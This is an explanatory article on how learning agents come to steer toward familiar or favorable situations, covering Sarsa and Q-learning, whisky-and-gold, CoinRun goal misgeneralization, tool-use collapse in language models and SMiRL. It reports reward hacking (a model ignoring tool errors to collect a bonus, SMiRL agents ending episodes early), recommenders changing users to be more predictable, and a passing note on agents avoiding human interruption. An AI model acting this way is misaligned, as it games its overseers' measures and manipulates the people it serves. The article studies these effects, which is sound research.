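# Agents That Steer Their Own Situations Toward Familiar or Favorable Contexts

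## What does it mean for an agent to steer its own situation?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts repeatedly on its surroundings and receives a new situation after each action. Examples include a warehouse robot, a program that recommends news articles, and a chatbot with access to a computer. An agent steers when its actions change which situations it meets next. This is unrelated to "activation steering", a technique for editing a language model's internals. Every agent steers in this broad sense. A robot that turns left, for example, meets different objects than it would have if it had turned right. A narrower and more contested question is whether learning makes agents steer toward situations that resemble their training or situations in which they score well. The answer affects how much a test can reveal, because a tester who chooses the situation does not find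 out which situations the agent would have brought about by itself.

### A robot that collects cans

The standard vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates it with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The agent is the part of the robot that makes its high-level decisions. The state is the information the agent uses to decide, which in this simple version is only whether the battery is high or low. The possible actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, return to base and recharge. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action, with one point for every can and minus three if the battery dies and a person has to rescue the robot. A policy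 is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. An episode is one run from start to end, such as a working day, after which the robot starts again from its charger.

Recharging earns the robot zero points. It is valuable only because it leaves the robot with a high battery, and a search that begins with a high battery can never end in a rescue. The textbook agent therefore already steers its own situation, and its designers want it to.

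### Where an agent spends its time

When the robot runs for a long time under one policy, the share of time it spends in each state is the policy's state-visitation distribution. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the long-run version as the fraction of steps on which a given state and action occur together, averaged over the randomness of the run, in the limit as the number of steps goes to infinity. Summing over actions gives the share for the state alone, which can be written d(s).

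Many papers use a variant that gives early steps more weight. In *On the Global Optimum Convergence of Momentum-based Policy Gradient* (2021) it takes this form:

d(s) = (1 − γ) × Σₕ γʰ × P(sₕ = s)

P(sₕ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step h, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one.

Either version allows a useful rewriting of what the agent earns. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives it for the discounted case, where a constant factor also appears. In the long-run case the average reward per step, J, is simply

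J = Σₛ d(s) × r(s)

where r(s) is the average reward that the policy earns per step while in state s. Time has dropped out. What remains is a sum over states of how often the agent is there, multiplied by how well it does there. If training replaces an old policy with a new one (marked with a prime), the gain splits exactly into two parts:

J′ − J = Σₛ d′(s) × [r′(s) − r(s)] + Σₛ [d′(s) − d(s)] × r(s)

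The left-hand sum is the gain from acting better in the states the agent visits, and the right-hand sum is the gain from being in better states. A single action often contributes to both, as when the robot's search finds a can and drains the battery, but the decomposition still holds.

An example with two rooms shows how much the right-hand sum can matter. Suppose the robot trained mostly in the office kitchen and seldom entered the lounge. On each step in the kitchen it stays with probability 0.9, and on each step in the lounge it returns to the kitchen with probability 0.5. Over a long run, departures from the kitchen must balance returns. If k is the share of time in the kitchen, then 0.1 × k = 0.5 × (1 − k), so k is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. If a small change in the policy raises the probability of staying from 0.9 to 0.98, the balance becomes 0.02 × k = 0.5 × (1 − k), and k rises to 0.5/0.52,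 or 96%. The average stay in the kitchen increases from 10 steps to 50.

If the robot earns 1 point per step in the kitchen, where it is good at picking up cans, and 0.4 in the lounge, where it is not, the old policy averages 0.90 points a step and the new one 0.98. The robot is no better at picking up cans in either room. To gain as much without changing how it moves between rooms, it would have had to raise its score in the lounge from 0.4 to 0.86. An engineer who watches only the average reward cannot tell whether the robot got better at picking up cans or spent more time in the kitchen.

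### Shifts that a system causes itself

The move from 83% to 96% is an example of distributional shift, a change in the mix of inputs that a system receives. Many such shifts are not caused by the system's behavior. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a crash-prediction program that is trained on summer data and then receives data from snowy roads. They call the shift auto-induced when the system's own outputs cause it. If somebody had locked the lounge door, the robot's inputs would also have changed, but the shift would not have been auto-induced.

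Auto-induced shift may be desirable. A device that warns drivers of collisions will, if it works, receive fewer examples of collisions. The shift is less welcome in a news recommender whose makers score it on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting its users better, as the makers intended, or by changing the users so that they are easier to predict. Inflammatory stories might change who the users are by driving moderate readers away, and repeated exposure to a topic might change what a given user clicks on.

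Krueger and colleagues distinguish between the existence of such an opening and a learner's exploiting it. An incentive for a behavior is present when the behavior would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would come to perform the behavior more often than chance; otherwise it is hidden. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually performs the behavior. For the recommender, an incentive to drive users away is present as soon as some types of user are easier to predict than others. A myopic learner's training counts only the immediate result of each action, not the effect on tomorrow's audience, so one would expect the incentive to stay hidden from it. In experiments, however, some training methods revealed it anyway. A learner may also fail to pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because the effect of a recommendation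 on the audience is too hard to learn or because other ways of improving accuracy work better.

This vocabulary guards against a common slip, which is to show that an agent would profit from steering and then conclude that it steers.

### Familiar is not the same as favorable

The kitchen in the example was both familiar and favorable. These properties are distinct, though they often occur together because agents tend to do well where they have practiced. A situation is familiar when it resembles what the agent encountered in training or earlier in the episode. It is favorable when the agent's policy scores well there by the measure used in training. A rug on which the robot got stuck every day of training is familiar but unfavorable. A new office with bare floors and a can on every desk is unfamiliar, but the robot may do better there on its first morning than it ever did at home.

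Experiments can easily confound a context's being familiar with its being favorable. Green, Wilson and Stevens (2024), in *Background selection for camouflage shifts in accordance with color change*, studied chameleon prawns, which change color over weeks to match the seaweed they live on. They kept green prawns on red seaweed and red prawns on green seaweed for 30 days, and at intervals let the prawns choose between the two. As the prawns changed color, the probability that an initially green prawn chose the red weed rose from 0.33 to 0.53, and the probability that an initially red one chose the green weed rose from 0.41 to 0.60. Green and colleagues interpret this shift as behavior that reinforces camouflage, which would make the new weed attractive because it had become favorable. But the prawns had also lived on that weed for a month, and an individual prawn's color, or how well it matched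 the weed, did not predict its choice. That result fits familiarity at least as well as it fits camouflage.

It is even harder to say what counts as familiar for a language model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of questions and had them choose one from each pair to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. A language-model pipeline produced the rest by taking what models write when given complete freedom and generating questions that would elicit it. This free writing varies little; a rating model labeled 84% of 400 free essays "contemplative". Nearly every model chose the questions built from free writing most often, ahead of troubleshooting requests, even though many had been trained heavily on code.

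This is weak evidence that models prefer the familiar to the favorable. Free writing is at best a rough guide to what resembles a model's training, and training on code does not guarantee high scores on Quora's troubleshooting questions. The quality of the writing may also explain the choices, since a language model wrote the free-writing questions, people wrote the others, and Wang and colleagues found that models favor well-written questions. They also raise the possibility that models with preferences will steer interactions toward the tasks they prefer. Their forced-choice experiments did not test this, because the experimenters supplied both options.

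### Four explanations of the same movement

Suppose an agent ends up more and more often in situations it handles well. This could happen in at least four ways.

Steering could be a side effect of feedback. The agent's outputs alter its inputs, and the result happens to suit it, though nothing in training favored that result. Krueger and colleagues note that removing the incentive for a behavior does not prohibit it, and it may still occur incidentally. Feedback can also move an agent away from familiar states without any reward for doing so. *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a policy that learned to route agents by imitating an expert planner. The policy does no searching, works from observations instead of the full state, and makes some errors, so its moves can lead to states missing from the expert's examples.

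A second possibility is that reward reinforced a habit. On days when the robot happened to linger in the kitchen, it collected more cans, so training made lingering more likely. The policy need not represent why lingering leads to more cans.

The designers may also have made the destination an objective, for instance by adding a bonus for every minute the robot spends in rooms like those in its training data. This bonus rewards the robot for being in the room, whereas the habit developed from collecting cans, and the room mattered only because the robot was good at collecting them there.

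Finally, an agent may steer toward a familiar or favorable situation by reasoning from knowledge of its own abilities. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested parts of this reasoning. They offered language models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure, and chose the tasks so that a model had an even chance of being able to solve each one. The model estimated its chance of success on each contract and decided whether to accept it. Every model overestimated its chances, but the decisions were consistent with maximizing expected utility given those estimates. The models were therefore choosing tasks based on their assessments of themselves. Some corrected for their overconfidence as failures accumulated in the conversation. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting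 only about half of the offers, the ideal rate. GPT-4.1 barely changed its acceptance rate and roughly broke even.

Research from 2026 suggests that this weakness persisted in later agents. In one case reported in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model reviewing finished work predicted a success rate of 77% when the true rate was 22%. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) found that agents often continue with tasks that require a capability they lack, though GPT-5.5 was better than others at telling which tasks it could do. If an agent with this weakness steered by reasoning, it would head for situations it judges favorable, and those judgments may be wrong.

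### Moving the competence and watching the agent

One can tell these explanations apart by changing where the policy is competent, holding all other rewards fixed, and checking whether the agent's movements shift to match. In the two-room office, the robot could be given a gripper that works on the lounge carpet but fails on the kitchen tiles, while the number of cans in each room, the points per can and any bonuses stay the same. The lounge is then the favorable room, although the kitchen is still the familiar one.

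This is the reasoning of *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which identifies an agent as something that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse goes right because the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the cheese moves to the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse goes left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not adjust if the pipe were wider. The paper argues that this kind of adaptation separates directed influence from incidental influence.

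When the adaptation happens also matters. Kenton and colleagues point out that most policies trained by reinforcement learning would change only if someone retrained them. Under their strict definition, the training process is an agent but the finished policy generally is not. The gripper experiment therefore needs one observation before any further training and one after.

If reinforced habit keeps the robot in the kitchen, it will stay there at first and move to the lounge only after further training has rewarded it for collecting cans there. A robot that reasons about its own abilities can switch rooms without retraining, as soon as it discovers what the new gripper does. If the designers' bonus is responsible and outweighs the cans, the robot will stay in the kitchen both after that discovery and after the further training, and will leave once the designers withdraw the bonus and retrain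 it. If staying in the kitchen is a side effect, there is no reason to expect the robot's choice of room to depend on the gripper at any point.

Language models complicate this because they can adapt within a conversation while their weights stay fixed, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 did with the contracts. A model might pick up a habit and drop it within an hour. A negative result also doesn't rule out reasoning, because a model that overestimates its performance in every context would predict no gain from moving to another one.

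In *Performance-dependent movement*, Munar-Delgado, Pulido and Edelaar ran a version of the experiment on wild tree sparrows in a reserve in Madrid. They put electronic tags on the birds' legs, randomly assigned each bird to one of two types, and set up feeders that opened only for one type or the other. All the feeders stood together at first, and then the researchers gradually moved each type's feeders to a separate area with nest boxes. Of the 41 birds that had visited feeders in both areas before nesting, 85% bred in the area where the feeders opened for them. An earlier attachment to one area cannot explain this pattern, because the types were assigned at random. Happening to live near the right feeders cannot explain it either, because all 41 birds had found both sets.

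So the sparrows moved to where they were more competent, though perhaps because those areas had become familiar. The feeders reached their final positions in September, and by the breeding season a bird had probably spent months feeding in the area that suited it. An experimenter could separate competence from familiarity by swapping which feeders the tags gave access to late in the winter, once the birds had settled, and seeing which birds moved.

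## Why would an agent learn to avoid situations it handles badly?

An agent can learn to avoid situations it handles badly without estimating its own ability, as long as training counts its later mistakes against the earlier actions that led to them. On-policy learning does this because it values an action by what the agent, errors included, will do next. Off-policy learning may not, because it can value an action by what a different policy, such as the best one, would do. Two textbook algorithms that differ in a single term show how much this choice matters.

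### Sarsa and Q-learning

Both algorithms keep a table of numbers. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes action a in state s and then carries on. After every step the algorithm corrects one entry. The on-policy algorithm, Sarsa, takes its name from the five things it uses: the state, the action, the reward, the next state and the next action. Its rule is

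Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The off-policy algorithm is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. Its rule is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × maxₓ Q(s′, x) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, and s′ is the state it landed in. The discount factor γ again reduces the weight of later rewards. The term in brackets is the new estimate minus the old entry, where the new estimate is the actual reward plus the estimated value of what comes next. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference to add.

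The rules differ in which action's value in s′ they use to update Q(s, a). Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action the agent actually takes in s′. If that action is a blunder, its low value lowers Q(s, a), and over many visits Q(s, a) comes to reflect how often the agent blunders after taking a. Q-learning uses the highest value in s′, whatever the agent goes on to do there. A Q-learning agent still learns a low value for stepping off a cliff, but that low value doesn't affect the value of the action that brought it to the edge, because the update uses only the highest value available at the edge.

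### Walking along a cliff

The standard illustration comes from *Q-learning*, a section of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). An agent crosses a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every step and 100 for stepping into the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. Rewards are not discounted. The agent explores by moving in a random direction on 10% of its steps, and otherwise takes the action with the highest value in its table.

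Take a square on the cliff's edge, 8 steps from the goal. If the agent made no random moves from then on, going right would be worth −8, going up or left −10, and going down −113, which is the fall plus 13 steps from the start. Q-learning passes the best of these numbers, −8, back to the square before. Sarsa passes back whichever number belongs to the agent's actual move. A random move goes in each of the four directions equally often, so the agent goes right 92.5% of the time and in each other direction 2.5% of the time. The average is

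0.925 × (−8) + 0.025 × (−10 − 10 − 113) ≈ −10.7

The 2.7-point gap is how much the agent loses by being unsteady on one square. In Sarsa's table, these losses add up along the edge.

The same arithmetic can compare whole routes. The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge and down to the goal, in 13 steps. The cliff lies to the right of the start and directly below ten squares on the edge, so on 11 of the steps a random move in one particular direction causes a fall. Counting only the steps of the route and the direct penalty for falls, the agent loses about 13 + 11 × 0.025 × 100, or 40.5 points, on the edge route. The route along the top row takes 17 steps, but the only risk of falling is at the start, so the agent loses 17 + 2.5, or 19.5 points.

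In Sutton and Barto's experiment, Q-learning learned the route along the edge and occasionally fell off, while Sarsa learned a longer route through the upper part of the grid. In the book's plot of 500 episodes, Q-learning earns less reward per episode than Sarsa, even though its route is the best one for an agent that never slips. *On-Policy Learning*, a textbook section on the same algorithms, gives the example of a robot whose optimal route may pass near the top of a flight of stairs, which is dangerous while the robot is still exploring.

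An agent that rarely moves at random should prefer the edge. If ε is the share of random moves, the expected penalty is about 13 + 275ε along the edge and 17 + 25ε along the top row, so the edge is better when ε is below 1.6%. The row in between takes 15 steps, and falling from it takes two slips. The edge beats that row only when ε is below about 0.8%. Sutton and Barto note that both algorithms would end up on the optimal route if the agent gradually stopped exploring.

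So Sarsa's choice of route depends on the agent's error rate, but it changes only with further training. If we reduced the random moves and froze the table, the agent would stay on its roundabout path. The gripper experiment would show the same pattern for a reinforced habit. The table also doesn't separate the agent's clumsiness from the danger of the place. According to *Temporal Difference Learning*, an online guide to the book, Sarsa's values, unlike Q-learning's, include the losses from exploration.

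Q-learning does account for bad luck that comes from the environment. Suppose the agent never explored near the cliff, but wind blew it in a random direction on 10% of its steps. The wind's effects would appear in the rewards and next states that both rules use, so Q-learning would also avoid the edge. It ignores only errors that the agent could in principle stop making. This is sensible if the agent is about to stop making them, but if the agent will keep making them, Q-learning's predictions will be wrong.

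### Whisky and gold

The cliff walker is equally likely to slip anywhere, but it loses more reward when it slips at the edge. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) introduces a task in which one state makes the agent itself less competent. The agent walks through a small grid to a gold coin, losing 1 point per step. Reaching the coin earns it 50 points and ends the episode. On the way, it can drink whisky, which earns it 5 points but makes 90% of its subsequent actions random. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky, so in principle it can adapt.

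The 5 points for drinking don't make up for the delay that follows. Before drinking, the agents in the experiment moved randomly 20% of the time, so they went in the intended direction on 85% of steps and directly backward on 5%, a net gain of 0.8 squares per step. After drinking, they went in the intended direction on 32.5% of steps and directly backward on 22.5%, a net gain of 0.1. In open space, moving four squares takes about 5 steps before drinking and about 40 after. Walls shorten the delay somewhat by blocking some of the backward moves, but it still easily outweighs the reward.

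An off-policy learner values the state after the whisky by what the best policy would earn there, and the best policy is still to walk straight to the gold. By that measure, drinking the whisky gains 5 points and loses nothing. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, a deep-learning descendant of Q-learning, and it learned to drink the whisky. When they replaced its update rule with Sarsa's, it learned to avoid the whisky and scored higher. They trained each version for a million steps from 20 random starting points and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. Since the two versions differed only in the update rule, the comparison is good evidence that the agent learned to avoid the whisky because the new rule counted its own later errors.

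The two families overlap. Rainbow normally adds up several actual rewards and then estimates the rest. Leike and colleagues switched this feature off because, with three actual rewards, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. Those rewards reflected the random moves the agent made after drinking, so the update included some of its later errors, even though the final estimate still assumed the best action. They left out a third algorithm, A2C, because it does not explore by making random moves at a set rate, which is the rate the whisky changes.

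Here the designers wanted the agent to avoid situations it handles badly. The same sensitivity to disturbances in its actions can be unwelcome when the disturbance is a person interrupting it.

### Heading for where the coin used to be

An agent may keep returning to the same kind of place for reasons other than avoiding situations it handles badly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still dodged obstacles skillfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, where there was no longer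 a reward.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The agent was skilled enough to reach the coin elsewhere, and the end of the level no longer gave any reward. Somebody who saw only the agent's destination might wrongly conclude that it was returning to the place where it performed best.

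The researchers made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was returning to a familiar spot. Each of the 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through into space it had never seen in training. It had learned to move right. The critic, the part of the system that estimates values, had instead learned to give its highest values to positions next to the wall. In a comparison of 950 images, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. So neither familiarity nor competence at the destination explains where this agent went.

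Training had rewarded the movement, as it had rewarded Sarsa's detour. The two explanations imply different remedies. Sarsa's agent will change its route if it makes fewer random moves and keeps training. The CoinRun agent needs training levels where the coin is not at the right-hand end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Even without those levels, the agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so it had not learned to ignore coins entirely.

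### Do language models choose the methods that work for them?

Reinforcement learning for language models usually relies on policy-gradient methods, which have the current model attempt a problem many times and then make the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. Leike and colleagues classify these methods, like Sarsa, as on-policy, because the model's own failures affect what it learns. We would therefore expect training to move a model toward whatever it does well, but there is little direct evidence for this. Most of the evidence concerns which method a model uses on a problem it is given, and none of the experiments below trains a model to choose its tasks.

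*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) reports the cleanest experiment. The researchers gave a small model arithmetic problems in an unfamiliar number system. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model could reason forward from the start, which suits the first type, or backward from the result, which suits the second. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on worked examples that used each strategy half the time on both types, so the two strategies were equally familiar. The model then picked between them at random and solved about 80% of the problems. Next, the researchers applied reinforcement learning with harder problems and a reward only for correct answers. In all three runs, the model learned to match the strategy to the problem, and accuracy rose to at least 95%.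 Models that had seen only forward reasoning leveled off at about 60%, and models that had seen only backward reasoning leveled off at about 50%.

Because familiarity was equal, the shift must have come from the strategies' success rates. A habit of reasoning backward whenever the starting number is missing would also explain it, so the shift doesn't show that the model assesses its own ability. When the researchers made 90% of the training problems the first type, about 90% of the reasoning became forward reasoning. An observer could mistake this kind of change for a general preference.

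A short calculation shows how the same pressure can lock a model out of a method it has not yet mastered. Suppose a model uses method A on a share x of its attempts, that A succeeds with probability p and the alternative with probability q. The expected reward is J = x × p + (1 − x) × q. If a single number θ sets the model's preference for A in the usual way (a logistic function), then the direction in which training pushes θ is given by

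dJ/dθ = x × (1 − x) × (p − q)

Training responds only to current success rates. If A succeeds 50% of the time and the alternative 60%, training reduces the use of A even if practice would have raised its success rate to 80%. As x, the probability of using A, approaches 0, training also changes it more slowly in either direction. The factor x(1 − x) is about 0.25 at x = 0.55 and about 0.02 at x = 0.02, so a neglected method would recover slowly even if it became the better one.

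In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe what they call a learning trap, in which a model stopped using operations it handled badly. They taught a model that handles images and text to zoom in on parts of a picture or select frames from a video while it reasons. The model was new to these operations and much better at reasoning in words. Under reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, the share of attempts that used the visual operations fell from about 55% to zero in 240 training steps. According to Su and colleagues, this happened because the operations often failed, and so earned less reward than reasoning in words, and because many of the questions could be answered without them.

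They then added a bonus for using the operations on questions where the model seldom used them. Use of the operations fell for the first 50 steps, stayed level for about 150, and rose after step 200, eventually to about 80%. The model trained without the bonus did worse for having dropped its weak method. It scored 81.1% on V*, a test of fine visual detail, against 84.3% for the model with the bonus, and averaged 2.5 points less over four tests. However, a version trained with the bonus that had seen no examples of recovering from a mistake learned to call the operations, ignore the error messages and answer from the text, which earned it both the bonus and the reward for a correct answer.

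This is the closest parallel to the cliff walker among language models, and Su and colleagues did track how often each way of reasoning succeeded. Other researchers have seen similar collapses and explain them differently. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a visual model that used tools on about 20% of questions early in training almost stopped using them while its accuracy rose, and the same happened with a larger set of questions. The paper suggests, but does not establish, that this happened because direct answers are shorter and therefore easier to optimize. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) attributes the collapse to how training divides credit among the steps of an attempt. *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) reports another collapse and acknowledges that its reward, 80% for accuracy and 20% for format, gave the model no direct incentive to use tools. *Learning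 When Not to Act* (2026) shows the opposite drift, in which a small model calls tools for trivial questions after reinforcement learning. Telling these explanations apart would require varying a tool's reliability while keeping the length of the attempts and the rules for credit the same.

Training on success can also teach a model to favor one method even in situations where another works better. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) studied models from the Qwen2.5-Math family that could solve math problems by writing code or by reasoning in words. During reinforcement learning, they switched almost entirely to words. Words had worked better from the start on two of the test sets, but code had worked better on a third, Minerva, and performance dropped there. A model that chose the method with the higher success rate in each situation would have kept using code on Minerva.

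Not every change of method comes from success. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a dispute over experiments that rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. The model's accuracy on a standard test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. One explanation is that a limit on the size of each update amplified the model's existing tendency to reason in code. Another is that its training data contained test problems. Others argue that the limit's effect is too small to matter and that the gain depends on how strong the model was to begin with. If the first explanation is right, a model can shift its methods even when its rewards don't depend on whether it succeeds.

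*Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a result closer to CoinRun. They trained a model on factual questions, for which web search helps, and mathematical ones, for which running code helps. In some runs they attached an irrelevant tag to every factual question. The model then searched the web on 40.1% of grade-school mathematics problems that carried one such tag and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. Tags attached to the mathematical questions had no comparable effect on the use of code. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence, because accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% in training while accuracy on the mathematical ones hardly moved. This evidence is only suggestive, because the model learned to use only one tool well. If the explanation is right, a model comes to favor a tool because it worked, and then uses it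 where it doesn't.

There is even less evidence about the choice of tasks. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models on a text version of whisky and gold without training them on it. The models' average scores ranged from 43.8 to 47.9 points. The estimated maximum was about 45, which must be a rough estimate because one average exceeded it. High scores also don't show that a model took its own later clumsiness into account. The paper's reinforcement learning experiments used other tasks.

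Barkan and colleagues offered language models coding contracts, and the models chose which to accept when prompted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts over time but got no better at telling which ones it could complete. Its profits rose because it turned down more contracts of both kinds. Across the models that improved, most of the gain came from this general caution. Several smaller models became worse at telling the two kinds of contract apart as they gained experience.

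## What happens when an agent is rewarded for staying in familiar states?

In the cliff and whisky experiments, the agents earned their reward by completing a task, and they avoided certain states only because those states interfered with it. Designers can also reward familiarity directly, by scoring an agent on how closely each new state resembles earlier ones. What the agent then learns depends mostly on its surroundings. If they keep changing on their own, the agent has to learn to hold them steady, but if nothing changes until the agent acts, it can collect the reward by doing nothing.

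### How SMiRL scores familiarity

*SMiRL* (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning), by Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), is the standard example of rewarding an agent for staying in familiar states. The surprise of a state is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to it, so an unlikely state has high surprise.

Each episode repeats one cycle. The agent acts and observes the next state, s′. Its reward is

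r = log p(s′)

where p is a probability model fitted to the states that the agent has seen so far in the episode. The agent then refits the model with s′ included and acts again. After a batch of episodes, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of this reward. Because the model starts afresh each time, a familiar state here is one that resembles what the agent met earlier in the same episode.

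In Tetris, the model records the fraction of past steps on which each square of the board held a block. It treats the squares as independent, so the reward for a board is a sum of log probabilities, one per square. Berseth and colleagues used a 4-by-10 board. Suppose each of the 40 squares has been in its usual condition, full or empty, 90% of the time. A board with every square in its usual condition earns 40 × log 0.9, or −4.2. A board with ten squares in their unusual condition earns 30 × log 0.9 + 10 × log 0.1, or −26.2.

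For continuous measurements, such as the angle of a robot's joint, the model is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Leaving out a constant, the reward for each measurement s is

r = −log σ − (s − μ)² / 2σ²

The first term rewards a narrow curve, and halving σ adds 0.69 to the reward for a measurement at the mean. The second term penalizes distance from the mean. An agent can therefore gain by passing through surprising states if they lead to steadier ones. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter. Building is unfamiliar, but afterward the robot is no longer exposed to the weather.

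Under this reward, the same Tetris board can earn −4 in one episode and −26 in another, depending on what came before. This breaks the Markov property, the assumption in standard algorithms that the current state contains everything relevant to the next state and reward. Berseth and colleagues restore it by giving the policy the model's parameters and the number of steps so far, along with the state. These determine what any next state will earn and how the model will change. In one variant, a neural network first compresses the state. The property then no longer holds exactly, because the network keeps changing during training, but they found that this did no harm in practice.

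### Skills from an unstable world

The experiments compared SMiRL with two methods that reward novelty (ICM and RND) and with an "oracle" agent that received the task's real reward. In Tetris, across six random seeds, SMiRL learned to play almost perfectly. It stopped losing games, matching the oracle, even though it received no reward for clearing rows. Clearing rows keeps the board familiar because uncleared blocks pile up into boards the agent has not seen before. The novelty-rewarded agents built increasingly varied piles, and their scores fell during training.

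Two scenarios based on the shooting game Doom gave a similar result, again over six seeds. SMiRL learned to dodge the fireballs that enemies threw, while the novelty seekers got worse with training. Berseth and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid in three precarious positions, with 12 seeds for each: sliding toward a cliff, standing on a treadmill moving backward, and balancing on a pedestal while objects hit it. SMiRL reduced falls in all three, while novelty seekers jumped off the cliff and the pedestal. On the treadmill, SMiRL by itself learned to jump forward but not to walk well. It walked better with an added bonus for novelty.

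A fourth environment, HauntedHouse, tested whether the agent would accept more surprise at first to reduce it later. Enemies chase the agent through a building, and it can escape to a safe room through doors that change position in every episode. With SMiRL alone, the agent did not explore enough to find the room. With an added bonus for visiting new locations, the agent learned to search for the doors, which raised its surprise early in the episode and greatly lowered it afterward. The two rewards can work together because the bonus measures novelty across all of training, while SMiRL measures it within one episode. Berseth and colleagues do not state the number of seeds for this experiment.

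In all these environments, the familiar states were also favorable by the game's own measure, because deaths, falls and explosions look unusual. During training, however, agents could also reach familiar states by doing badly. In Doom, agents learned to end the episode as quickly as possible, because a new episode returned them to a similar starting position. Berseth and colleagues had to make the player invulnerable to stop this. In Tetris, an agent could keep entropy low by stacking its pieces in one tower and losing quickly, so the researchers made the board reset without ending the episode. SMiRL's success at these games therefore depended partly on designers blocking easier ways to return to a familiar state.

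Designers can also choose what counts as familiar. When Berseth and colleagues started the model's history with pictures of a box or a checkerboard, the agent arranged its Tetris pieces to match. A humanoid that also received a reward for walking learned faster and fell less when they added eight recordings of walking to its history.

### Standing still in a maze

Whether an agent learns anything useful from SMiRL depends on how disordered its environment becomes when it acts without purpose. Berseth and colleagues measured this with entropy, the average surprise of the states an agent visits. In Tetris, SMiRL's entropy was 11.9 below that of an agent acting at random, and the novelty seeker's was only 1.5 above it. Disorder in Tetris builds up without any effort from the agent, and removing it takes skill. In the Atari game Berzerk, SMiRL's entropy was only 2.9 below the random agent's,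 while the novelty seeker's was 17.2 above it. Most of the variety in Berzerk comes from purposeful action, and Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games for this reason.

*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) compares agents in two small worlds. In one, butterflies move at random, and an agent trained to minimize surprise learned to catch them, since a caught butterfly no longer changes the scene. In the other, a maze where nothing moves except the agent, it learned to stand still. An agent trained to maximize surprise explored the maze until it found the goal, but did not catch the butterflies.

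### The dark room

The agent in the maze is an engineered example of a problem that critics have long raised with the free energy principle, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. SMiRL draws on this theory. According to Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, an organism survives only if it keeps its physical states within certain bounds, so it must keep its long-run average surprise low. Free energy is a quantity that approximates surprise and is easier to compute. An organism can lower it through perception, by changing its predictions to fit what it senses, or through action, by changing what it senses to fit its predictions. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009) summarizes the idea: "if you search out things you expect, you will avoid surprises."

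Critics asked why animals do not, in that case, find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Thornton, Friston and Clark debated this "dark room problem" in 2012 in the form of a conversation. Friston answered that surprise depends on the model that makes the predictions. The signals in a dark room have low entropy, H(s), but the quantity that matters to an organism is H(s|m), its average surprise given its model m. Suppose evolution has given an animal a model in which darkness has a probability of 1% at any moment. Each moment in the dark then produces −log 0.01, or 4.6 units of surprise. For a cave animal whose model gives darkness a probability of 99%, the figure is only 0.01. The first animal should therefore leave the dark room, while the cave animal should stay.

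Friston's answer does not work for SMiRL because it depends on expectations that experience cannot easily overwrite. A SMiRL agent's model has no built-in expectation of light, so after enough time in a dark room it will predict darkness. The agent has something like built-in expectations only when its designers supply a history, and its own experience gradually dilutes that history.

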